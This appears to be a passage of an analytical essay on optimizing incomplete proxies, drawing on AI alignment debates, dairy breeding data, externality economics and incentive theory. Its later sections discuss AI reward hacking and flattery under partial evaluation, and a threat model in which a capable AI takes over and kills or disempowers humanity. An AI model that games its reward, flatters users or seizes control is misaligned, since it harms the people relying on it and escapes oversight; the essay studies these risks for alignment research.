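### Is a small error as bad as an omission?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all reduce some component of value to zero, so we can learn little from them about smaller errors. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs of faces hardly ever leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Grace suspects that leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, made by someone writing down human values from memory, which was closer to the expected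 method in 2009 than learning from data was.

Grace adds that people would probably still disagree somewhat after long reflection, so human values occupy a region rather than a single point. Letting an AI with values inside that region decide the future would be no worse, on average, than letting other people decide it.

The divergence formula supports her on small errors. If the optimizer uses weights of 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% when the true weights are all 25%, it wastes only about 1% of the budget. For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the error, so halving every error cuts the loss to about a quarter. This result applies only when the list of values is complete and the model has steeply diminishing returns. The restaurant example showed that even a complete list can fail without steeply diminishing returns.

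A weakness of her comparison with faces is that an image generator produces typical faces and does not search for the most face-like image possible. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), similarly distinguishes recognizing a cat in an unusual photograph from creating the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that the second task requires a much more accurate concept of a cat, because the search directly exploits any flaw in the concept. He therefore expects errors in an AI's values to matter less if it only rejects certain actions than if it optimizes the long-term future.

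Yudkowsky has at times made the stronger claim that even small errors are ruinous. Carlsmith quotes him as writing that the value of the result would fall off rapidly if someone began to mutate an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness. The closest thing to a formal argument for this that Carlsmith has seen is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law (the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it). Two utility functions may agree closely over familiar states but no longer be correlated across the far larger space that a strong optimizer searches. In that case, the state that scores highest on the wrong function is no better by the right one than a random state.

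Carlsmith observes that this argument is incomplete without an account of when and why the correlation fails. The argument also applies between people. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would each find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless, and the same might be true of one person before and after reading a book. Anyone who finds that absurd has to explain what prevents it, and the explanation might also apply to some AIs. Carlsmith calls the existing arguments under-developed, but accepts the conclusion for AIs that optimize extremely hard for long-term goals that are not exactly right.

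The dispute has also moved away from the omission of a single value. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky explains that his 2025 book with Soares does not rely much on the fragility thesis, because current methods are too crude to produce an AI that shares nearly all human values and lacks just one. He expects training to get some terms roughly right on familiar cases, but he expects the outcomes that score highest on those terms to be far from what developers hoped for.

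### Armstrong's puzzle

Stuart Armstrong asks in *The reverse Goodhart problem* (2021) why we expect strong optimization of a proxy to reduce true utility when it could equally well raise it. Let P be a proxy and V a true utility that matches P in familiar conditions but falls when an optimizer pushes P further. Then V′ = 2P − V also matches P in familiar conditions. If P rises from 10 to 20 while V falls from 10 to 4, V′ rises from 10 to 36, so optimizing the same proxy would benefit someone whose true utility was V′.

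Commenters replied that V′ has the proxy built into it, as it would if GDP were the proxy and someone valued twice GDP minus human flourishing. One of them proposed that we should expect two quantities to diverge under strong optimization unless there is a good reason, beyond a past correlation, for them not to. Armstrong found this useful. He concluded that overoptimization reflects something specific about human values, since using a proxy doesn't explain it by itself.

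Substitutability is a plausible candidate. If ρ could exceed 1, concentrating resources on one value would be better than spreading them. At ρ = 2, the four-value world scores 25 with an equal split but 50 with everything put into one value, so an optimizer that ignored the other three would reach the best possible state. One commenter gave the example of a game with an expert strategy and a beginner's strategy, where a player gains by neglecting the beginner's strategy. People specialize in games and careers, but few would want a whole society to have only one good thing.

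Armstrong also notes that fragility depends on the choice of variables. A *smooth minimum* is a function that stays close to the smallest of several quantities, as the constant-elasticity function does when ρ is very negative. If the objective's variables were smooth minimums, an optimizer couldn't raise one of them while letting a quantity inside it collapse. Armstrong expects fragility to be much weaker in that case. This protects only quantities that somebody included in one of the minimums.

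### Can other capital replace nature?

Environmental economists have debated for decades how far other forms of capital can substitute for natural capital, and have tried to measure it. Supporters of *weak sustainability* hold that each generation should pass on at least as much total capital as it received, but may replace forests and fisheries with factories and knowledge of equal value. Supporters of *strong sustainability*, such as Herman Daly, hold that some natural capital has no replacement, so each generation must preserve it separately. Daly often pointed out that once fish are scarce, more boats won't increase the catch.

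Economists can estimate ρ by comparing what richer and poorer people would pay for the same environmental improvement. They usually learn this from surveys, because nature seldom has a market price. Let x be the goods a person buys and n the nature that everyone in a region shares. With equal weights, the constant-elasticity formula implies that a person would give up (x ÷ n)^(1 − ρ) units of goods for one more unit of nature. If people with 10% more income would pay 7% more, then ρ is about 0.3 and the elasticity of substitution is about 1.4.

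Such surveys have usually found that willingness to pay rises with income, but less than proportionally. Under this formula, ρ is then above zero, which favours the weak side because it means people treat nature and other goods as imperfect substitutes.

But the surveys mostly cover limited changes, such as a cleaner river or a larger reserve, and the formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same even as nature falls to zero. People need some minimum of clean water and breathable air. If only nature above that minimum can replace other goods, the elasticity falls towards zero as nature approaches the minimum, and substitutes turn into complements. An optimizer that ignored nature would push it towards that minimum, far outside the range of the surveys.

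## Does the real world force a trade-off with what was left out?

The real world often forces a trade-off with omitted attributes, but usually a looser one than the models assume. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint function makes every attribute compete with every other throughout the feasible set. Dairy breeding shows that real trade-offs can be much looser. For decades, American breeders selected Holstein cows mainly for milk, and the cows became less fertile. Fertility began to recover around the time breeders gave it some weight, and milk yield kept rising.

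### Where the assumption fails

An hour of work, a hectare of land or a second of computing time can serve only one purpose at a time. If people waste none of these, they can get more of one good only by accepting less of another.

Most real situations are less efficient than that. A hospital that replaces a badly designed form frees up nurses' time, so it can shorten waiting lists without making patients less comfortable. New technology has a similar effect because it enlarges the feasible set. Both let an optimizer raise its proxy for a while without doing harm, but neither changes the eventual outcome. If the limit x + z ≤ 10 becomes x + z ≤ 20, the plan with the most x still has no z. Growth protects z only while resources increase faster than the optimizer can use them.

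An omitted good is better protected when producing a good in the proxy also produces it. A farmer who raises sheep for meat usually gets wool too. An optimizer chooses actions rather than attributes, and most actions change several attributes at once. The more attributes a proxy includes, the harder it is to raise them all without raising others that usually accompany them. Some omitted goods are also inputs to the proxy, like the sleep that the pupil needed to study. These links can keep an omitted attribute above its floor permanently.

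A strong optimizer can sometimes break such a link. For example, breeders have developed sheep that shed their coats, so a farmer who wants only meat no longer has to produce wool worth shearing.

### What selection for production did to farm animals

Breeders estimate each animal's genetic merit, combine several traits into one score, called a selection index, and breed from the animals that score highest. The index is a proxy, and any trait that matters but has no weight in it is an omitted attribute. In *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco describe selection as optimization that improves the selected traits and worsens traits that conflict with them.

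*Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed more than 100 studies of these losses. The clearest losses were in meat chickens, which breeders had selected almost entirely for body weight. In one study, 9.7% of birds from a 1991 commercial strain died within 42 days, compared with 2.2% from a 1957 strain. A leg bone disorder affected 47.5% of the 1991 birds and 1.2% of the 1957 birds. In an experiment on pigs, 41.5% of boars from a line selected for fast, lean growth had weak hind legs, compared with 28.1% of unselected boars.

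Male turkeys bred for meat became too heavy to mate naturally. Meat production depended on natural mating for offspring, so this could have stopped the selection, but artificial insemination let breeders continue.

The evidence on dairy cows was less consistent. In one experiment with 20 Holsteins, cows selected for milk took 217 days after calving to conceive, compared with 74 for unselected cows. But a larger difference in yield doesn't always mean a larger loss, and another experiment found no significant difference in how fertility changed over the years. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) again found harm to health and welfare across livestock farming, often worse in intensive systems.

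Rauw and colleagues explain the losses by resource allocation. An animal has limited energy and nutrients, and whatever it uses for growth or milk is unavailable for fighting infection, coping with stress or reproducing. In the theory they use, the resources consumed by different functions add up, while the components of evolutionary fitness multiply. Natural selection therefore favours intermediate levels of each component, just as an even split was best when utility was the geometric mean of four values. Breeders who select for production shift resources away from that balance. Rauw and colleagues expect traits outside the breeding goal to lose resources first, which is the second step of the argument about incomplete objectives, applied to an animal's body.

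A formula predicts the size of such side effects. If breeders select on trait 1, trait 2 changes in each generation by

i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

Here i is the intensity of selection, h₁² and h₂² are the heritabilities of the two traits (the shares of their variation that are genetic), and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two traits' genetic values rise and fall together.

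Suppose that i is 1, the heritabilities of milk yield and fertility are 0.25 and 0.04, and r is −0.5. Each generation of selection then raises milk yield by 0.25 standard deviations and lowers fertility by 0.05. The loss is small enough to miss at first, but it reaches half a standard deviation after ten generations. If r were −1, genes that improved milk yield would always harm fertility in proportion. At −0.5, some animals have above-average genes for both traits, so breeders who measure both can improve both. In the studies of first-lactation cows that Rauw and colleagues collected, the correlation between milk yield and days to conception ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, which is a substantial conflict but well short of a complete one.

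Two traits can be genetically correlated without competing for resources. One gene may affect both for some other reason, or two genes may sit so close together on a chromosome that animals usually inherit them as a pair. Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019), in *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, found 198 genes with known fertility functions in or near regions that selection had changed. In those regions, the effects on milk and fertility conflicted more than in the genome as a whole. They concluded that variants harmful to fertility had spread along with selection for milk. Where the correlation arises only because the genes are close together, a calf can inherit the good variant of each, and the cow's energy budget doesn't force a trade-off between milk and fertility.

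### Holstein fertility before and after breeders counted it

From 1964 to 2004, average milk yield in US Holsteins rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a year, while the time needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Ma and colleagues could separate the effects of breeding from those of farm management because the University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, in the same conditions as another line selected for milk. The selected line followed the national trends, while the unselected line's yield and fertility stayed the same.

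Norman, Guinan and colleagues give a similar figure in *Reproductive status of cows in Dairy Herd Improvement programs*. From 1960 to 2000, the interval from calving to conception lengthened by 37 days, and selection for yield caused about three quarters of that increase.

The national index focused on production until 1994, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. It then added productive life, a measure of how long cows stay in the herd, which indirectly favoured fertile cows. In August 2003, it added daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) reports that this trait received 7% of the total emphasis. The change was modest. For recently tested bulls, scores under the old and new formulas had a correlation of 0.98.

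The next table uses figures from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* for the extra fat and protein per cow that came from genetic improvement.

| Period | Genetic gain in fat and protein (pounds) | Holstein fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 81 | falling |
| 1980–1990 | 129 | falling |
| 1990–2000 | 117 | falling, more slowly from 1994 |
| 2000–2010 | 103 | beginning to recover |
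| 2010–2020 | 218 | rising |

Milk volume also kept rising. Holsteins now give about 28,000 pounds a year, up from 13,000 in 1960. Norman and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2020, the share of first inseminations that led to pregnancy rose from 32% to 38%, and the average number of inseminations per pregnancy fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

Genetic gain in fat and protein slowed by 12% in the first decade of the new index, then more than doubled. The acceleration followed the 2009 introduction of genomic selection, which estimates an animal's merit from its DNA, so breeders don't have to wait for its daughters to produce milk. Cole reports in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that the rate of gain in protein almost doubled for US Holstein bulls. Breeders had become much stronger optimizers, and this time fertility improved alongside production.

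The index was not the only cause of the recovery in fertility, which began around 2000, before the 2003 revision. Farmers were also improving feed, housing and the timing of insemination. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that observed pregnancy rates have risen more than genetic merit since 2000, so management must have played a large part. But genes still matter under the same management. In one study the paper describes, first-time mothers in the best quarter for genetic pregnancy rate conceived 30 days sooner than those in the worst quarter.

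A revised model, due for use from August 2026, shows the genetic trend rising, whereas until recently official estimates suggested it was flat or still falling. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Reintroducing Reproductive Performance Traits* (2026) explains that the old model sometimes attributed the effects of management decisions to genetics. For example, it used the same start date for rebreeding in every herd, 50 days after calving, although many farms choose a different date.

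### How strict was the trade-off?

Breeders can still gain milk faster by giving fertility less weight. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) publishes several breeding indexes for farms with different needs. The table uses its figures to compare what each index would achieve in ten years, assuming equally strong selection. Net merit is the standard index, fluid merit suits farms paid mainly for milk volume, and grazing merit gives fertility about two and a half times its usual economic value because grazing herds need to calve in season.

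| Index | Milk (pounds) | Fat and protein (pounds) | Daughter pregnancy rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid merit | +1,920 | +201 | −0.5 |
| Net merit | +1,540 | +208 | −0.2 |
| Grazing merit | +1,150 | +161 | +0.4 |

Switching from net merit to grazing merit would reduce the gain in milk by about a quarter and turn a slight decline in pregnancy rate into a slight rise. Fertility doesn't account for the whole difference, since the indexes also weight other traits, such as longevity, differently. The fertility column predates the 2026 revision.

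The table supports part of the shared-resource assumption. Each bull that breeders choose for his daughters' fertility replaces one that would have added more milk, so the capacity to select is a limited resource. But the trade-off is in how fast each trait improves, and milk yield rises in every row. Selecting on net merit keeps pregnancy rate nearly level with only 4.4% of the emphasis on pregnancy and conception rates, although the weight on longevity probably helps too.

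The recovery doesn't show that a cow with a fixed supply of feed and care could keep gaining in both milk yield and fertility. *Impact on U.S. Dairy* credits genetics with 62% of the increase in fat and protein since 1970, which leaves 38% for better management. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* notes that extra feed and better management can improve an animal's fitness only until resources become limiting again. After that, any further gain has to take resources from another function, such as resistance to disease.

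Fertility was also unusually well protected for an omitted trait. A cow has to calve to start producing milk, so infertility costs farmers money, and it shows up in their records. Net merit has no term for heat tolerance, and Misztal and Lourenco list greater sensitivity to heat among the problems the industry has informally reported under genomic selection. Even the traits in the index count only as far as they affect profit. USDA acknowledges that selection for health and longevity may have further benefits to consumers, but leaves them out of the calculation.

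### Would a very capable AI spare the Earth?

Unlike a breeder, who needs the cow, a very capable AI might need nothing from people. It could use up any slack, separate goods that now come together and replace inputs that people now provide. The exceptions to the shared-resource assumption would then protect humanity less and less. A different reason for hope is that sparing humanity would take almost none of the AI's resources.

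In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to surround the Sun with solar collectors would not leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, even though Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than one part in two billion. He compared this to Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he put at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is about $77, and Arnault does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. As in the exchange argument, the AI has no reason to give up even a little sunlight for something it doesn't value.

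Yudkowsky also rejected the hope that people could support themselves by trading with the AI. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. But the principle doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. For example, horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed.

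Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a different view in a 2023 reply to Nate Soares. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity. He thought sparing people would mainly delay the AI, rather than deprive it of sunlight. Very fast industrial growth would ruin the Earth's climate, and keeping the planet habitable might slow the AI by about a month. So even a tiny preference about whether people lived would outweigh the gain in resources. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend a far larger share of their income on things they hardly care about.

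Yudkowsky and Christiano can both be right about how much an AI would give up by sparing humanity, because they disagree mainly about what the AI would want. How much concern is enough also depends on the form it takes. If the AI values humanity's survival as a single all-or-nothing outcome, it will spare the Earth's sunlight when that outcome is worth more to it than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what it could do with the Sun's whole output. If its utility is logarithmic, as in the formula for the loss from wrong weights, a weight of one billionth gives people a billionth of the Sun's output, about twice what the Earth receives. But if it adds up units of energy, with a weight of 1 on those it uses itself, even a weight of 0.9 on those people use will leave them nothing, just as the head teacher whose proxy was x + 0.9y left no untested hours.

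Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore holds only if the AI has some goal that more energy always serves, it does not care enough about living people, and no one can restrain it. Christiano's holds only if the AI has some concern, in a suitable form, for people as they are, and no stronger wish to harm or alter them. Soares doubts that training would produce such concern, since an AI with a faint liking for something humanlike might prefer to satisfy it with something other than actual people living as they wish.

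Sparing people would take few of the AI's resources only once it is secure. An AI still fighting for control may find that killing people is the easiest way to win, and sparing them could then mean losing everything. Christiano himself thought an AI takeover was about as likely as not to kill billions of people.

His argument also covers only survival. If an AI left people the Earth and its present sunlight, they might be no worse off than before, so the actual proxy loss could be zero. The ideal proxy loss could still be enormous, because people would have lost any control over the rest of the Sun's output and everything beyond it.

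## What does economics say about unpriced and unmeasured goods?

Economists expect firms to overuse whatever they get free and workers to neglect whatever nobody measures, though not always to the extreme. A firm's profit is a proxy for its value to society, but it omits everything the firm neither pays for nor sells. An employee's bonus is likewise a proxy for good work. Governments and employers have long been trying to correct both.

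### A free river

An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction. The economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, explained such effects by comparing two returns on an investment. The private return goes to the investor, while the social return also includes what everyone else gains or loses. Investors look only at the private return, so they invest too much in activities that harm others and too little in activities that benefit others. Pigou's examples include factory smoke, which costs a town money for washing, cleaning and extra artificial light, and a lamp at a private door, which also lights the street.

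Suppose a firm earns 10w − w² from using w units of a river to carry away its waste, and each unit causes 4 in damage to people downstream. The table shows how much of the river the firm uses at different charges. The net benefit is the firm's earnings before the charge, minus the damage.

| Charge per unit | Units used | Earnings | Damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
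| 2 | 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 21 | 12 | 9 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the river is free, the firm uses 5 units, although 3 would be best. Pigou recommended taxes on activities that harm others and subsidies for those that help them. Here a tax of 4 per unit, which equals the damage, makes 3 units the firm's most profitable choice. Even a tax of half that amount recovers three quarters of the lost benefit, but a charge high enough to keep the firm out of the river is worse than no charge.

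The firm stops at 5 units because a sixth would lower its earnings from 25 to 24. If the river has 20 units, 15 of them stay clean even though the firm places no value on clean water. This differs from the exchange argument, in which freeing more of the ignored variable always raised the objective. A firm uses a free good until using more would not raise its earnings, and that point may come long before the good runs out.

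But this protection can disappear as demand grows. Four such firms would use all 20 units. A single firm with a better process that earned 100w − w² would also use all 20, since it would want 50.

Pigou also describes tenant farmers whose leases don't cover the condition of the land when they leave. This omission does little harm early in a long lease, because the tenant will still be there to benefit from good soil. Towards the end, tenants often take so much out of the land that its yield is markedly lower for some years afterwards.

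Landlords and governments tried to fill this gap, but some of their solutions were also incomplete. Courts in Ireland set fair rents that relied heavily on what a farm was visibly producing when the rent came up for review. Pigou repeats the story of two brothers who divided a farm into shares of equal value. The court cut the rent of the brother who farmed well by 7.5% and that of the brother who farmed badly by 17.5%.

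### Coase's reply

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists asked only how to restrain whoever causes harm. Preventing harm to the people downstream harms the firm, so the choice is which harm to allow. In the last row of the table, the river is perfectly clean, but everyone together is worse off than when the firm could use it for free.

A tax can also miss a cheaper solution. Suppose the people downstream could prevent all the damage with a filter that costs 3. The best plan is then to install the filter and let the firm use 5 units, for a net benefit of 22. Even with the filter installed, a fixed tax of 4 per unit would hold the firm to 3 units, for a net benefit of 18.

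Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would find the best plan themselves. Without a filter, cutting the firm's use from 5 units to 3 costs it 4 in earnings and saves 8 in damage. If the people downstream pay the firm 6 to make the cut, each side gains 2. If the law instead gives the people downstream the right to a clean river, the firm will buy permission to use 3 units. The firm uses 3 units either way, but the people downstream end up 18 worse off than with a clean river in the first case (6 in payment and 12 in remaining damage) and at least break even in the second.

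Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. He thought government regulation could well be an improvement where smoke affects many people, but also that economists tended to overestimate its advantages. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* observes that economists were most interested in the first four sections of Coase's article, which fill seven and a half of its 44 pages and come before the discussion of bargaining costs.

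Bargaining can protect an omitted attribute only if someone who cares about it can offer something that the optimizer's objective includes. The people downstream can bargain with the firm because they have money, which the firm wants.

### What happened when sulphur had a price

Sulphur dioxide is a modern counterpart to Pigou's smoke. The gas comes mostly from power plants burning fossil fuels. It harms people's lungs and causes acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. A 1990 US law capped power plants' total emissions and, from 1995, let companies trade the right to emit. A plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances, so every ton it emitted cost it the price of an allowance.

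The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the scheme. Its *Progress Reports* show that plants in the scheme emitted 1.5 million tons in 2016, 91% less than in 1990. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024) reports that the amount of sulphate falling in rain and snow on the eastern US dropped by 73% between 2000–2002 and 2020–2022. Lakes and streams in the Adirondack Mountains, the Catskills and New England became better able to neutralize acid.

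The cuts also seem to have been cheap. According to *US Program to Cut Acid Rain has Helped the Planet*, an account of the early results by the campaign group Environmental Defense, plants polluted 30% less than the law allowed, at a fraction of the projected cost.

The price of allowances was only one reason emissions fell. EPA also mentions later regulations and a rapidly changing energy sector. The cap mattered at least as much as the price because it limited total emissions. Trading determined which plants made the cuts, but however cheap allowances became, companies could not buy more than the government had issued.

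The price did not undo all the earlier damage either. According to a government report described by SciTechDaily, 30% of Adirondack lakes were still receiving harmful amounts of acid rain in 2006–08, and many sensitive forests and waters were unlikely to recover fully.

### Paying for the part you can measure

A regulator can charge for sulphur because instruments can measure it, but employers have no instrument for much of what they want from their staff. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for their publications. Orphanages were meant to place children in good homes, but a director's budget and prestige depended on how many children lived there, so some orphanages made adoption very difficult.

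Kerr urged organizations to align their rewards with the behaviour they wanted. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes later researchers for reducing this advice to the design of bonus schemes, as if measuring and paying were enough to get the desired behaviour.

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when a bonus does more harm than good. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and bears a personal cost that rises with effort. Suppose the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on each, and let d be the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces. The best bonus per unit of measured effort is then

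B₁ − d × B₂

The employer should pay for measured work based on its value minus the value of the work it displaces.

| Unmeasured effort displaced (d) | Best bonus |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (the tasks help each other) | 5 |
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0 |

In the last row, the employer should pay no bonus for valuable work, even though it can measure that work perfectly. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, any positive bonus should be even smaller.

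Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a homeowner and a building contractor is more extreme. The contract can reward finishing on time but not care or courtesy, and a job done without care is worth nothing to the homeowner. An hour spent on speed takes the contractor as much effort as an hour spent on care, so any bonus for speed, however small, leads him to spend every hour on speed (a corner solution), and the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus. Under that contract, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he divides it as the homeowner asks.

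This could explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the remaining profit, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A large bonus for this year's sales could encourage a manager to let the business run down, because the manager, unlike a franchisee, wouldn't bear the loss in resale value. The pattern fits the theory but is only a weak test of it, since Holmstrom and Milgrom built the theory partly to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages.

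Their model also supports two remedies that don't change the measure. An employer can split a job, such as teaching, and pay a strong bonus only to whoever does the easily measured part. An employer can also forbid distractions, such as personal phone calls. This rule should be stricter where the work is hard to measure, because workers paid by results, such as salespeople on commission, already have a reason to get back to work.

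### How law and custom fill the gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and almost no real contract does. In the paper's example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete but leaves out exceptions that both sides assume, such as a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten.

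Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and courts can't verify some facts. People also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each reason in AI. Developers fail to foresee side effects, save on engineering, don't know how to make a system learn certain goals, and plan to revise the reward later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should design systems with these errors in mind.

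The multitask model's lesson for employers also applies to AI developers. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but can hardly reward it for letting other drivers in. Rewarding speed at less than its full value may therefore produce better driving overall. If an important outcome can't be rewarded at all, it may be best not to reward an easily measured one either.

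Yet people work under incomplete contracts every day without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that law and custom in effect add the missing terms, and they illustrate this with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because otherwise she might have to pay for it, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed.

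Developers could not simply copy these norms into the robot, because the norms vary too much. Breaking the vase might be acceptable if the boxes held urgent medical supplies, but perhaps not if the vase were sacred to the patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, much as people feel guilty even when no one punishes them.

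Language models can already predict many such judgements but, like the genie, may not act on them. Norms also have gaps, because communities develop them for things that people commonly do. A strong optimizer may find an action that nobody has yet had a reason to condemn.

### The multitask model applied to AI agents

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea directly to AI. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, with diminishing returns in each. Developers evaluate some of these qualities and miss the rest. The agent behaves as if it gave each quality the weight

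- λr + (1 − λ)w, if the developers evaluate it
- (1 − λ)w, if they don't.

Here w is the quality's true weight and r is its weight in the reward. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent acts on the reward rather than on concern for what its developers want. Developers could estimate λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and the developers evaluate only one of them, with a reward weight of 1. If output is the square root of effort, the agent's effort on each quality is proportional to the square of the weight it places on that quality. At λ = 0.8, the agent places a weight of 1 on the evaluated quality and 0.2 on the other, so it puts 25 times as much effort into the evaluated one.

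| λ | Share of effort on the unmeasured quality | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 39% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 17% |
| 1 | 0 | 29% |

The last row is the original school, where the head teacher cared only about scores. The other rows show how much a little concern for the true goal can help. An agent that is half driven by its reward loses only a twentieth of the value. This result depends on the square root, which makes the first bit of effort on a neglected quality extremely productive. If returns were constant, the agent would put all its effort into the measured quality at any λ above zero.

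Wang and Huang prove that, whenever λ is above zero, the agent never gives an unmeasured quality more effort than is best, and the total value falls short of the best possible. They also define each quality's *distortion index* as the agent's weight divided by the true weight. Developers could calculate it before releasing a system, using the reward model to find r and surveys or experts to estimate w. For example, if human raters find it hard to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an unwelcome right one, the index would be higher for pleasing users than for accuracy, and the developers could expect flattery.

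The index has the same value, 1 − λ, for every unmeasured quality, so it can't show which omission will be the most harmful. Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too little effort if its index is below 1. This is wrong, because whether a quality gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the reward weight in the example falls to 0.5. The index is then 0.6 for the measured quality and 0.2 for the unmeasured one, but the measured quality still gets 90% of the effort, when half would be best.

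Wang and Huang argue that when an agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a database, each tool can go wrong by itself and each pair can go wrong in combination. The number of qualities to check therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities developers can check falls towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the distortion grows without bound.

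The first step follows from their assumptions, but the conclusion does not. Suppose every pair of tools adds one quality, developers can evaluate five qualities per tool, and λ is 0.8. The table compares two ways of setting the reward. In one, every evaluated quality has a reward weight of 1. In the other, the evaluated qualities have equal weights that always sum to the total number of qualities.

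| Tools | Qualities | Share evaluated | Loss, weight of 1 each | Loss, fixed total shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 3% | 3% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 24% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 7% | 88% |

With a weight of 1 each, the loss peaks at about 25%, when developers evaluate a sixth of the qualities, and shrinks as that share falls further. Each evaluated quality still gets far too much effort, but there are too few of them to take much effort from the rest. The loss approaches 100% only if the reward on each evaluated quality gets stronger as the evaluated share falls. This may happen when a developer trains an agent hard on a handful of tests, but Wang and Huang's assumptions don't imply it.

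The paper considers the objection that one evaluator could judge an agent's whole performance with a single score, and replies that such a score measures only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator. But true utility is also a single number, and an agent that maximized it would neglect nothing. The theorem therefore applies only to proxies that omit part of what matters, not to every finite evaluation.

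Wang and Huang accept that careful reasoning might improve both accuracy, which developers check, and coherence, which they don't. This would reduce the neglect of unchecked qualities. They suggest testing their claim by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody rewards.

### Where the comparison with firms fails

An employer can weaken a bonus and rely on the worker's other motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay and are willing to do that work the way the employer prefers. An optimizer that maximizes only its reward has no other motives. Cutting its reward to a tenth doesn't change what it does, because the plan that maximizes x also maximizes 0.1x.

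In Wang and Huang's model, weaker rewards help only when λ is below 1. At λ = 0.8, cutting the reward weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the unmeasured quality's share of effort from 4% to 34% and reduces the loss from 17% to 1.4%. At λ = 1, the unmeasured quality gets no effort at either weight. The advice to use weak incentives therefore applies to an AI system only if something other than the reward already gives it a reason to do good work.

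In some respects developers are better placed than employers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a worker has her own interests, while an AI system's goal comes from its designers, who can in principle change it without the negotiation a worker would require. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, noisy bonuses are expensive because workers must be compensated for risk, but an AI system needs no such compensation. Developers can also run the same system thousands of times under different rewards, which no employer can do with a worker.

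The penalties that fill the gaps in human contracts are harder to apply to AI systems. Dismissal, fines and a bad reputation deter people because people need an income and care what others think. These penalties would deter an AI system only if its objective gave it a reason to avoid them. A worker also has limited hours and gets tired, which limits how much she can do to raise her score on a flawed measure.

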